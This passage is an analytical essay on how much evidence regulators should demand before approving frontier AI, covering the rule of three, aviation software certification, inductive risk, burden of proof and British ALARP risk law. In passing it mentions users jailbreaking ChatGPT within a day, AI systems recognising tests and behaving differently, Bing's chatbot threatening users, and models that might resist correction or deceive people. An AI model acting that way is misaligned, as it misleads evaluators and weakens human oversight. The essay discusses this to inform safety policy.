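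Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path rests on the logician Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. If a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently clever AI may find it. But a proof may exist even if a company hasn't found it. And even if there is no proof, the violation might occur only in a situation that the axioms allow but the real world doesn't. A rule against running anything without a proof would therefore ban some safe systems too.

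A law requiring mathematical proof of alignment would ban every frontier model now on sale and in effect require companies to build a different kind of product. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification, and expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will mostly be ordinary code written with AI's help. In 2024 *Affirmative safety* found few formal guarantees of any safety property for frontier systems. Engineers can prove useful things about narrower products, such as that nobody can log in without a password, though even this can take enormous effort.

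### How many clean tests a number requires

A ceiling on the failure rate looks more modest, and for some failures it is. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The rule of thumb used for the crib latch, 3/*n*, gives the number of clean tasks it needs. The rule comes from finding the failure rate *p* at which *n* clean trials in a row would be only 5 per cent likely:

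(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The developer needs 30,000 tasks without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one task fails, the upper limit rises to about 1 in 6,300, and the developer would need roughly 47,000 tasks in total, with no other failures, to get back below its target. A computer can run that many short tasks fairly quickly. But if customers give the model a million tasks a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 10,000 still means almost 100 failures a day.

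Very rare failures require much more testing. To show that a flight computer fails less than once in a billion hours, an engineer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 computers at once would cut the time to 340 years.

Engineers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a system just meeting this requirement would run for over a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

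They then asked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. Using data on six programs, they estimated that finding just the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in a different way. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing. On their model, this observer should put the chance that it runs for another 1,000 hours without failing at only 50 per cent. To believe that it will probably last a million hours, the observer would practically have to believe this before the test. They also examined test data from a military-style command and control system, where testers had fixed faults as they found them. Total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the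 130th, but the average time between failures less than quadrupled. Testing tends to reveal the worst bugs early, and the rest take longer and longer to find.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers, which is that they can test many of their systems much faster than the systems will be used. A hospital might consult a model about a few patients a day, while the developer runs thousands of practice cases at once. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can work for a system that gets new inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If a system handles one input a day in use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 months.

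However, Butler and Finelli point out that somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. If the graders miss half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many clean results. This is a problem when the task is to write a long legal opinion or a large piece of software.

### Where AI tests break the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent of each other and resemble real use. AI developers have trouble with both assumptions.

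The first issue is whether the test questions are independent. A developer could easily produce 30,000 questions by writing 300 and making 100 small variations of each. If the model tends to get every variation of a question right or every one wrong, the developer has run closer to 300 independent tests, which can only rule out failure rates above 1 in 100.

Real use can also differ from the tests because users try to make the model fail. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Randomly chosen test prompts would almost certainly miss it, but once a user finds it and posts it online, the failure rate depends on how many people want to make nerve agents.

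Even honest users change their habits. Dalrymple and colleagues note that self-driving cars may become less safe if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around them. Some AI systems can also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. Developers often update their models too, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, so a clean record for one version doesn't automatically apply to the next.

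The ceilings on catastrophe risk in *Affirmative safety* are also hard to test, because each trial means releasing a model into the world and waiting. To support a claim that a release has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the rule of three would require 300,000 releases without one.

Nobody can do that, so developers would have to do what reactor analysts do and multiply together the chances of smaller failures. For example, a developer might use a second model to check the first one's answers. If each misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both will miss one in a million. But if the second model misses a tenth of the requests that the first one missed, both will miss one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many.

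Butler and Finelli describe an experiment on ordinary software by Knight and Leveson, who ran a million test inputs through 27 versions of the same program, written by different programmers. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places. Developers train many AI models on similar text with similar methods, which gives some reason to expect those models to fail on the same inputs too.

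### What aircraft certifiers accept instead

Aviation regulators stopped requiring a numerical failure rate for flight software because nobody could test it for 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini note that the American limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours excluded software faults. The industry's software standard set no maximum error rate either, because its writers didn't trust any method of estimating one. The FAA relies on development assurance instead.

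Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes what DO-178C, the current standard for aircraft software, requires. For the most critical software, engineers must be able to trace every requirement for the aircraft's systems to particular lines of code and to tests of that code, and every line of code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts against them even if it works perfectly.

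Littlewood and Strigini thought such methods fell "far short" of the assurance needed. Suppose a company has used a development method ten times, and every product turned out as reliable as required. If you had no opinion of the method beforehand, their formula gives a probability of 11 in 12 that the next product will be as reliable. That is encouraging, but the remaining 1 in 12 chance that it won't be is far greater than one in a billion. Other industries have kept statistical testing while admitting its limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends such testing for the most critical software, with the caveat that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

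The sceptics have a point, since regulators approved computer-controlled airliners without the kind of proof that some people now demand of AI. But regulators did require something in its place, and it is doubtful that AI developers could supply it.

The developer of a language model writes a training program, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can point to the numbers that implement a particular requirement. Zietsman quotes a report for the European aviation regulator, which found that in machine learning "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." He also blames the randomness in how models pick their words, but that is a smaller problem, since developers can mostly switch it off. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal methods are practical only for systems designed to suit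 them, whereas developers design frontier models mainly to be capable.

Zietsman's own answer is to apply the aviation rules to the written instructions that companies give their models, since a document can be complete even if a model is unpredictable. He is promoting a framework for doing this. Clear instructions are useful, but checking them shows a regulator what the company wants the model to do, not whether the model will do it.

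European standard-setters are working on a standard for AI in aviation that is closer to the original idea, and they aimed to finish it in December 2026. It would have manufacturers trace a model's training data and define the conditions in which the model may operate. It would also use statistical limits on performance. Tracing the data and defining the conditions partly substitute for tracing code, but the statistical limits are again subject to the rule of three.

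Another option is to rely less on the model. Under draft British guidance for nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If they needed better than that, they had to add separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, a hospital that uses a model to adjust doses could put a simple program between the model and the pump to block any dose above a fixed maximum. Engineers can verify this program however strange the model is. It wouldn't catch a dose that is too low, though, and this approach works best when there are only a few ways to cause harm. It is hard to see what the equivalent of a maximum dose would be for a model that can write software, send emails and give advice about chemistry.

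### Whether an impossible condition is unreasonable

If a law allows release only with evidence that no developer can supply, it is in effect a ban. Sceptics who call the law unreasonable because no developer can meet it still need to show that a ban would be unreasonable.

There are good arguments against such a ban. Patients still need surgery when a regulator rejects a surgical robot. Littlewood and Strigini mention that human surgeons are known to fail quite often, so even a moderately reliable robot might reduce the danger. A regulator who insisted on no more than one failure in a billion operations would leave patients with worse surgery.

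A ban can also prevent anyone from collecting the evidence needed to lift it. Littlewood and Strigini think that even if engineers achieved ultra-high reliability, they wouldn't know it until people had used the product extensively. Drugmakers regularly meet the FDA's standard, so campaigners who describe an impossible condition as the ordinary treatment of drugs or aircraft hide what they are asking for.

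Defenders of the demand reply that nobody is obliged to deploy an AI model. A company that can't supply the proof can still obey the law by keeping its model off the market, so the law doesn't unfairly punish it for failing to do something impossible. Blind people can't pass the eyesight test for a driving licence, and few would call the test unreasonable for that reason. Littlewood and Strigini themselves said that one may question the use of computers in dangerous settings when nobody can verify their reliability.

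Some campaigners also say openly that they want a ban, without disguising it as a safety test. The 2025 statement uses the word "prohibition". Miotti would forbid anyone outside a single international institution to train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk.

The reply shows that an impossible condition can be reasonable, but not that this one is. We accept the eyesight test because we have a good idea of what would happen if blind people drove. Refusing to approve an AI system also harms people other than its developer, such as patients.

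Suppose releasing a model would save 1,000 lives but might cause a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. If only lives saved and lost matter, the expected deaths equal the lives saved when the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 should therefore support a ban, and someone who thinks it is 1 in 10 million should oppose one. Testing can't settle which of them is right, for the same reasons that the developer can't prove the lower figure. A regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer will therefore keep the model off the market, while one who puts it on the critics will allow its release. Sceptics who want the burden on critics need a reason other than the developer's inability to meet it, because the critics can't meet it either.

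## Whether stricter demands on AI are special pleading

Sceptics do have another reason for leaving the burden with the critics, which is consistency. Nobody has proved that airliners or medicines are safe either, yet people use them every day. On this view, refusing AI models for lack of proof is special pleading, which means exempting a case from a general rule, or burdening it beyond the rule, without a relevant difference. The charge runs as follows:

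1. Passing tests never proves that a product is safe.
2. Governments approve products anyway.
3. AI doesn't differ from those products in any relevant way.
4. So a government that withholds approval from AI because tests can't prove it safe is engaged in special pleading.

A closely related objection is that the case against approval would also keep every crib, vaccine and aircraft off the market, since they too might fail in some situation that nobody has tested.

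Few people make the charge in exactly this form. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came close in 2023. TechSpot reports that he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe with asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Frank Whittle had applied for a patent on a turbojet that January, but nobody ran one until 1937. According to Gizmodo, LeCun also told the Financial Times that regulating AI then would be like regulating jet airlines before they existed. He has written elsewhere that nobody simply "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets, because engineers make things reliable by refining them repeatedly.

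### What happened with jets

Part of LeCun's point is that engineers can't make a machine safe before they know how it will work. This is plausible for an AI that nobody has built, but it has much less force for the models that companies sell today, since anyone can test those.

His point about refinement is more general, and the early history of jet airliners supports it. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean within three months, killing 56 people. Britain grounded the Comet, and engineers discovered that repeated pressurisation had cracked the cabins. De Havilland's own test cabin had lasted for more than 16,000 pressurisations, but neither of the two Comets had made more than about 1,300 flights. Engineers had earlier overloaded the test cabin, which accidentally made its metal more resistant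 to fatigue. Later manufacturers learned from this, and jets became very safe.

AI products can also pass tests that differ from real use in ways nobody has noticed. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting sepsis from the doctor's decision to treat it.

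The first two steps of the charge are therefore true. But refinement worked for jets because the early failures killed dozens of people rather than millions, and because governments could ground the aircraft. Someone who thinks the worst AI failure would resemble a Comet crash should be willing to learn from failures in both cases, but someone who thinks an AI failure could kill millions, or that nobody could switch the system off, can consistently accept this method for jets and reject it for AI.

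The second step also leaves out the evidence that governments require from drug and aircraft makers instead of proof. Under the same standard, AI developers would have to provide similarly strong evidence, which is more than American law now requires of them.

### Why a costlier mistake calls for more evidence

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner made a general argument that supports the principle that regulators should be surer when more is at stake. The evidence for a hypothesis is never conclusive, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject the hypothesis. Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive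 risk".

Critics such as Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept any hypothesis. A chemist can report a 2 per cent chance that the drug is poisonous and let somebody else decide what to do. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that Rudner's argument had faults but argues that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgements in practice. Jeffrey's reply also doesn't help a regulator, who has to decide whether to approve the drug.

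Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, argues that the consequences of error matter inside the research too. In her example, pathologists who examined the livers of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, had to decide whether ambiguous growths were cancerous. Counting them as cancer makes it more likely that regulators will restrict a harmless dose, while counting them as benign makes it more likely that they will leave people exposed to a harmful one. People who grade AI tests face the same kind of choice when a model gives half of a useful answer to a question about nerve agents. If the developer's own staff do the grading, they are also deciding how much danger the public should accept.

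Inductive risk provides a clear test for the charge of special pleading. A difference between AI and other products is relevant if it changes the benefit of release, the harm from failure or the reliability of the tests. Being new or hard to understand matters only if it affects one of these. It would be relevant if a faulty model could resist correction or fail everywhere at once, but anyone who claims this has to show that it is true.

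### A simple rule for release

The idea becomes more precise with some numbers. Suppose a product brings a benefit *B* if it turns out to be safe and causes a loss *L* if it doesn't. The probability that it fails is *p*, and keeping it off the market brings neither gain nor loss. The expected value of releasing it is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

Release is worthwhile if this is more than zero. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *B* > *p*(*B* + *L*), so the regulator should allow release only if

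*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If the loss is 100 times the benefit, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent, and if the loss is a million times the benefit, it is about one in a million. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 clean trials to support the first figure and about three million to support the second.

For example, suppose two programs would each bring a benefit of $1 million and each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. The first would do $100 million of damage if it failed, and the second would do $1 trillion. Releasing the first has an expected gain of about $990,000, while releasing the second has an expected loss of about $99 million. A regulator who approves only the first, even though both did equally well in testing, is still applying the same rule to both, that the expected benefit must exceed the expected damage.

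Under the release rule, a manufacturer can sell a crib latch that might slip in some untested bedroom, provided that a slip is unlikely enough given the harm it could cause. This also answers the objection that worries about untested failures would rule out every technology, as they would if any chance of failure were enough to block approval.

The rule compares releasing a product now with never releasing it, but regulators can often do better by testing it further. A further test that is certain to catch the failure prevents an expected loss of *pL*, so it is worth doing whenever it costs less than that. Suppose both programs have only a 1 in 10 million chance of failing. Both now pass, but a further test is worth up to $100,000 for the program that could do $1 trillion of damage and only $10 for the other.

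### When nobody agrees on the numbers

The obvious problem with the rule is that nobody knows what probability to put into it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a well-founded probability comes either from a record of similar events, as with car insurance, or from a precise model, as with poker. They think we have neither for AI catastrophe, so the probabilities people give are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

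This objection is serious, but it doesn't favour approval. A regulator who refuses to estimate *p* still has to decide, and approving a model amounts to betting that *p* is below the threshold. The rule can at least show what a supporter of release would have to believe about *p*, even if they would rather not state a probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations settled the matter. Such uncertainty seems like a good reason to gather more evidence, but not to treat the risk as zero in the meantime. If a quick observation can settle whether a disaster is coming, it makes sense to wait for it before doing anything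 that depends on the answer. But AI researchers, unlike the astronomers, mostly don't know which measurements to make.

A further problem is that keeping a model off the market can itself do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI could deprive defenders of tools for finding security flaws while attackers build their own. It could also leave many products dependent on the same few models, so that one weakness would affect all of them. If withholding a model causes a loss *W*, the threshold rises to

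(*B* + *W*)/(*B* + *L*).

If the benefit is 1 and the loss is 100, a *W* of 9 raises the threshold from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Regulators who ignore *W* will be too strict. But *W* is as hard to estimate as *L*, and developers have an interest in exaggerating it.

The objection that the argument proves too much is correct when the possible loss is treated as infinite. Some people think extinction would be almost infinitely bad, because it would also prevent all future lives. If *L* is infinite, the threshold is zero and no model can pass. Neither can a new vaccine or a particle accelerator, if there is a tiny chance it would end the world. Refusing the vaccine might also lead to extinction in some far-fetched way, and then the losses are infinite on both sides and the rule gives no answer.

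A finite loss avoids this, even if it is enormous. Suppose we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive now. If a model would save 1,000 lives, the threshold for a failure that kills everybody is about 1 in 8 million. If it would save 8 million lives by speeding up medical research, the threshold is about 1 in 1,000. So those who emphasise the size of the catastrophe can't ignore the size of the benefit. People could still win arguments by inventing ever larger disasters. A sensible precaution would be to count a disaster only if somebody can describe how it would happen and produce some evidence that the steps are possible.

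Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, without relying on the numbers, that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This gives sceptics the reason they lacked for putting the burden of proof on critics even if neither side can prove its case. However, a released model can also affect people who never agreed to the risk, and the belief that it is safe may be just as controversial. Other road users can reasonably object to a car with untested brakes even if they can't prove that the brakes will fail. The principle is more persuasive for products that endanger only their users, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept strict regulation of AI in highly consequential uses.

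### The charge in reverse

Some campaigners think AI companies already enjoy an exemption that other dangerous industries don't have. Miotti makes this argument about responsible scaling policies, which are voluntary plans under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities as it builds larger ones. The 2023 versions he criticises allow development to continue until auditors show that a model is dangerous. He says this reverses the usual burden of proof in high-risk sectors, where the company has to show that its activity is safe. He also objects that a company can abandon its policy if it thinks a competitor is taking unacceptable risks. Later events support his complaint about voluntary promises, since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

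Miotti is right that American AI developers don't need the kind of approval that drugmakers and reactor operators do, but neither do carmakers or ordinary software companies. He has to assume that AI belongs in the same category as reactors to call its treatment an exemption, and sceptics who accuse him of special pleading have to assume that it doesn't. Both charges depend on how dangerous AI is, which can't be settled by the rules for other products.

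He also overstates the requirement on reactor operators, writing that they must show a less than 0.1 per cent chance of increasing cancer risks for people living nearby. The figure comes from the NRC's safety goals, which aren't licensing conditions. The goals limit the risk of fatal cancer from a plant to 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

A burden of proof that drugmakers regularly meet would, for now, stop AI developers altogether. Miotti suggests that developers might have to show that a model can't deceive people on its own initiative, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But he concedes that AI experts don't know how to demonstrate safety in the way he wants. Large enough potential losses could justify the requirement, even though it wouldn't treat the two industries equally.

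### How much evidence a regulator needs before acting

Alongside the dispute about evidence that a model is safe, there is one about evidence that a regulation is needed. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants to keep the existing rules until researchers understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems. In a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues took a more limited position, wanting a high standard of evidence for risks if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies.

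Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all three and reply that too high a standard can prevent regulators from ever getting the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also easier for researchers to measure than others, and there is no record of harms that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and nine successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four with 95 per cent confidence.

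They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a useful warning about motives, as is their observation that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry ties it didn't disclose. But neither shows that the evidence about AI is good. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the doctor was wrong about the evidence available to him. There is no comparable body of evidence about AI catastrophe.

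The more useful part of Casper and colleagues' argument distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is about process. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, such as registering models, paying for outside risk assessments and reporting incidents, because these produce the missing evidence.

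Inductive risk supports this distinction, since a mistaken reporting rule costs much less than a mistaken ban. Suppose a ban would cost $10 billion in lost benefits and would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster, if one is coming. The ban is worth having only if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 100. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and has only a 1 per cent chance of alerting regulators in time to prevent the disaster is worth having if that chance is above 1 in 1,000. Regulators therefore need less evidence to justify the reporting rule, even though it is far less effective.

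Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the burden of the fifteen measures they propose. They call the downside of accidentally making some companies do extra paperwork "practically negligible", which may be true of registration but is less obviously true of all fifteen. Still, the two sides disagree less about policy than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor support policies to gather evidence, and many people who call for evidence-based policy also want companies to disclose more and governments to monitor harm after release.

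California has ended up in roughly this position. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly regulates process. The incident reports it requires could supply some of the evidence he found missing in 2024, if small failures happen before any large one.

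## Tolerable risk and the ALARP test

A regulator who only compares a product's benefits with its expected harm could approve it even if the maker could have made it much safer for a few pounds. British safety law avoids this by requiring employers to keep reducing most risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, even when the activity's benefits already outweigh its expected harm. The test appeals to people who think proof of safety is too much to ask of AI developers, because it allows some risk to remain, but it is more demanding than it sounds.

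### Gross disproportion

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a fatal accident in a coal mine. The Court of Appeal considered whether the Board could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road, and ruled against the Board. Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" means less than "physically possible". A mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion between them". Lord Justice Tucker added that cost counts for less as the risk gets greater.

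The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, still relies on this case. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, gives two examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously wouldn't be. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a precaution if the benefits exceed the cost. Under ALARP, it must adopt the precaution unless the cost is grossly greater than the benefits, so the law can require a precaution that costs several times the value of its benefits. HSE also ignores a company's size and finances when it decides what is reasonably practicable.

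### The three regions

A public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is. If they only tolerate it, they live with it for some benefit, but they keep it under review and reduce it further where they can.

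HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended this approach to workplace hazards in general and divided risks into three regions.

| Region | One person's risk of death per year | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
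| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until going further would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep up existing controls, and usually nothing more |

HSE describes these figures as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, roughly a twentieth of the limit. For most companies, then, the duty to keep reducing the risk matters much more than the limit.

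Limits on individual risk can miss accidents that kill many people at once. An explosion might be so unlikely that it adds little to any one neighbour's risk, but kill hundreds if it happens. HSE therefore has a separate limit for a single major industrial site, under which the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 per year. This figure comes from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after some improvements. It therefore reflects a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

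### What a safety valve is worth

Suppose a chemical company stores chlorine near some houses. Each year there is a 1 in 20,000 chance of a leak that would kill 40 people. An automatic shut-off valve would last 25 years and cut the chance to 1 in 200,000. On average, it would save

40 × (1/20,000 − 1/200,000) × 25 = 0.045 lives.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which advised inspectors of major chemical sites until HSE withdrew it, valued each death averted at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that rate, the valve is worth about £74,000. The figure reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of a person's life. In 2001, for example, HSE's figure of £1 million meant that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

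If the valve costs £300,000, or about four times its benefit, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP, whether the company must install it depends on the disproportion factor, which is how many times the benefit a precaution can cost before the cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for this factor. The withdrawn guidance assumed that it is at least 1 and rises with the risk, and mentioned 10 as a suggested maximum. With a factor of 3, the company would have to spend no more than about £223,000, so it could leave the valve out. A factor of 10 would raise the limit to about £743,000, and the company would have to install the valve.

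An inspector would have a good argument for a high factor here, because a neighbour who would certainly die in a leak faces a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, half the limit for the public. Above that limit, the company would have to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.

The valve reduces the neighbour's risk to 1 in 200,000, which is still in the tolerable region. The company must therefore keep answering two questions that HSE put to chemical operators: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

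### Why ALARP is not a licence to learn by accident

ALARP leaves some risk in place, and HSE tells its staff to expect some harm even when a risk is ALARP. This can sound like official approval for the way jet airliners became safe, with engineers correcting each design after it crashed. British regulators also learn from accidents. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run such activities, although few people had died on them before.

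But an operator whose activity is in the unacceptable region can't continue it on a promise to learn from the results. The limit on risk to any one person is firmer than the limit on the risk of large accidents. According to HSE's withdrawn guidance, when the only concern was that many people might die at once, inspectors didn't force operators to reduce the risk and looked for cheap voluntary improvements instead.

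The operator also bears the burden of proof. In the valve example, the company must install the valve unless it can show that the valve costs grossly more than it is worth. A regulator doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or in actual danger, because the Court of Appeal held in a 1993 case against the Science Museum that "risk" in the main British safety law means the possibility of danger.

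Most employers can start work without anyone's approval, and inspectors check on them later. But a nuclear power station needs a licence, and operators in several other dangerous industries must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. HSE can reject a safety case at the design stage or prevent further work.

Someone who recommends ALARP for frontier models therefore has to say which kind of workplace the models resemble. ALARP would change little before release if they are like an office, but would itself require pre-deployment evidence if they are like a chlorine store. Developers could probably make use of HSE's rule that it can't reject a design if the business couldn't achieve its basic purpose in any other way, though HSE expects such cases to be rare. They would surely argue that a model's dangerous abilities are inseparable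 from its useful ones.

### An AI model that fits the test

For some narrow AI systems, engineers can do the ALARP calculation much as they would for a valve. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that checks X-rays of welds for flaws. In a test on 246 images, including 64 of cracked welds, the model classified two of the cracked welds as sound.

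They then priced each outcome. An inspector costs £350 per image and repairing a crack costs £1,000, while a failed weld could cost tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. They compared using an inspector alone, the model alone, and an inspector to recheck any weld in which the model found a serious flaw. The best choice depended on the proportion of welds that were sound. If cracks were the only kind of flaw, the combined method was best when more than about 87 per cent of the welds were sound. The comparison favoured inspectors because it assumed that they never make mistakes.

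This worked because a weld has only a few possible flaws, and engineers can count the model's errors and estimate the consequences of each. A frontier model can fail in far more ways, and nobody has comparable data on the worst failures.

### Whether cost should count in European law

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", without mentioning cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, call this unworkable because a developer can always add one more safeguard.

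Their main evidence comes from medical devices. The international risk-management standard for these devices had treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP, until the Commission objected in 2010 and insisted that costs shouldn't count. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. One consultant advised putting any cost analysis in a separate document. The stricter wording may therefore have hidden the weighing of costs without stopping it.

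Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's 2023 draft. Its test was whether a risk was "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and it required developers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible".

The final Act, adopted in 2024, kept the Parliament's wording about technical feasibility but dropped "reasonably" from the judgement about acceptable risk. It limits the duty to risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information. It has no gross disproportion test or numerical limit. This is stricter than ALARP in that a technically feasible safeguard may be required even if it is extremely expensive, but looser in that the Act doesn't define how much remaining risk is acceptable. If the history of medical devices is a guide, companies will weigh the costs anyway, with less guidance than British operators get.

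These duties cover high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or policing. For frontier models, the Act refers more loosely to measures "proportionate to the risks", so someone still has to decide how much risk to allow.

### Risk thresholds for frontier models

A developer that releases a frontier model accepts some risk, whether or not it says how much. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that several companies had set capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. They found no company with a clear threshold for the risk itself.

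Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but they are only a rough guide to it. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen is less dangerous if few people would ask it to, or if safeguards stop most of those who do. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting from a tolerable level of risk, then working out which capabilities would push risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down.

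For example, suppose a regulator will tolerate one additional biological attack per 1,000 years. Analysts think that ten groups a year would try to use an unprotected model for such an attack, and that each would have a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. That makes one expected attack every ten years, so the safeguards must stop 99 per cent of attempts. If there are 100 such groups a year, the safeguards must stop 99.9 per cent. The developer has no way to test the estimate of how many groups there are, although it can test the safeguards.

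A threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after it has seen the results. It also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are still "highly unreliable", so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For now, they would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators also use their target for core damage to inform decisions without determining them, but they can calculate how often pumps and generators fail.

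### When the accident could kill everyone

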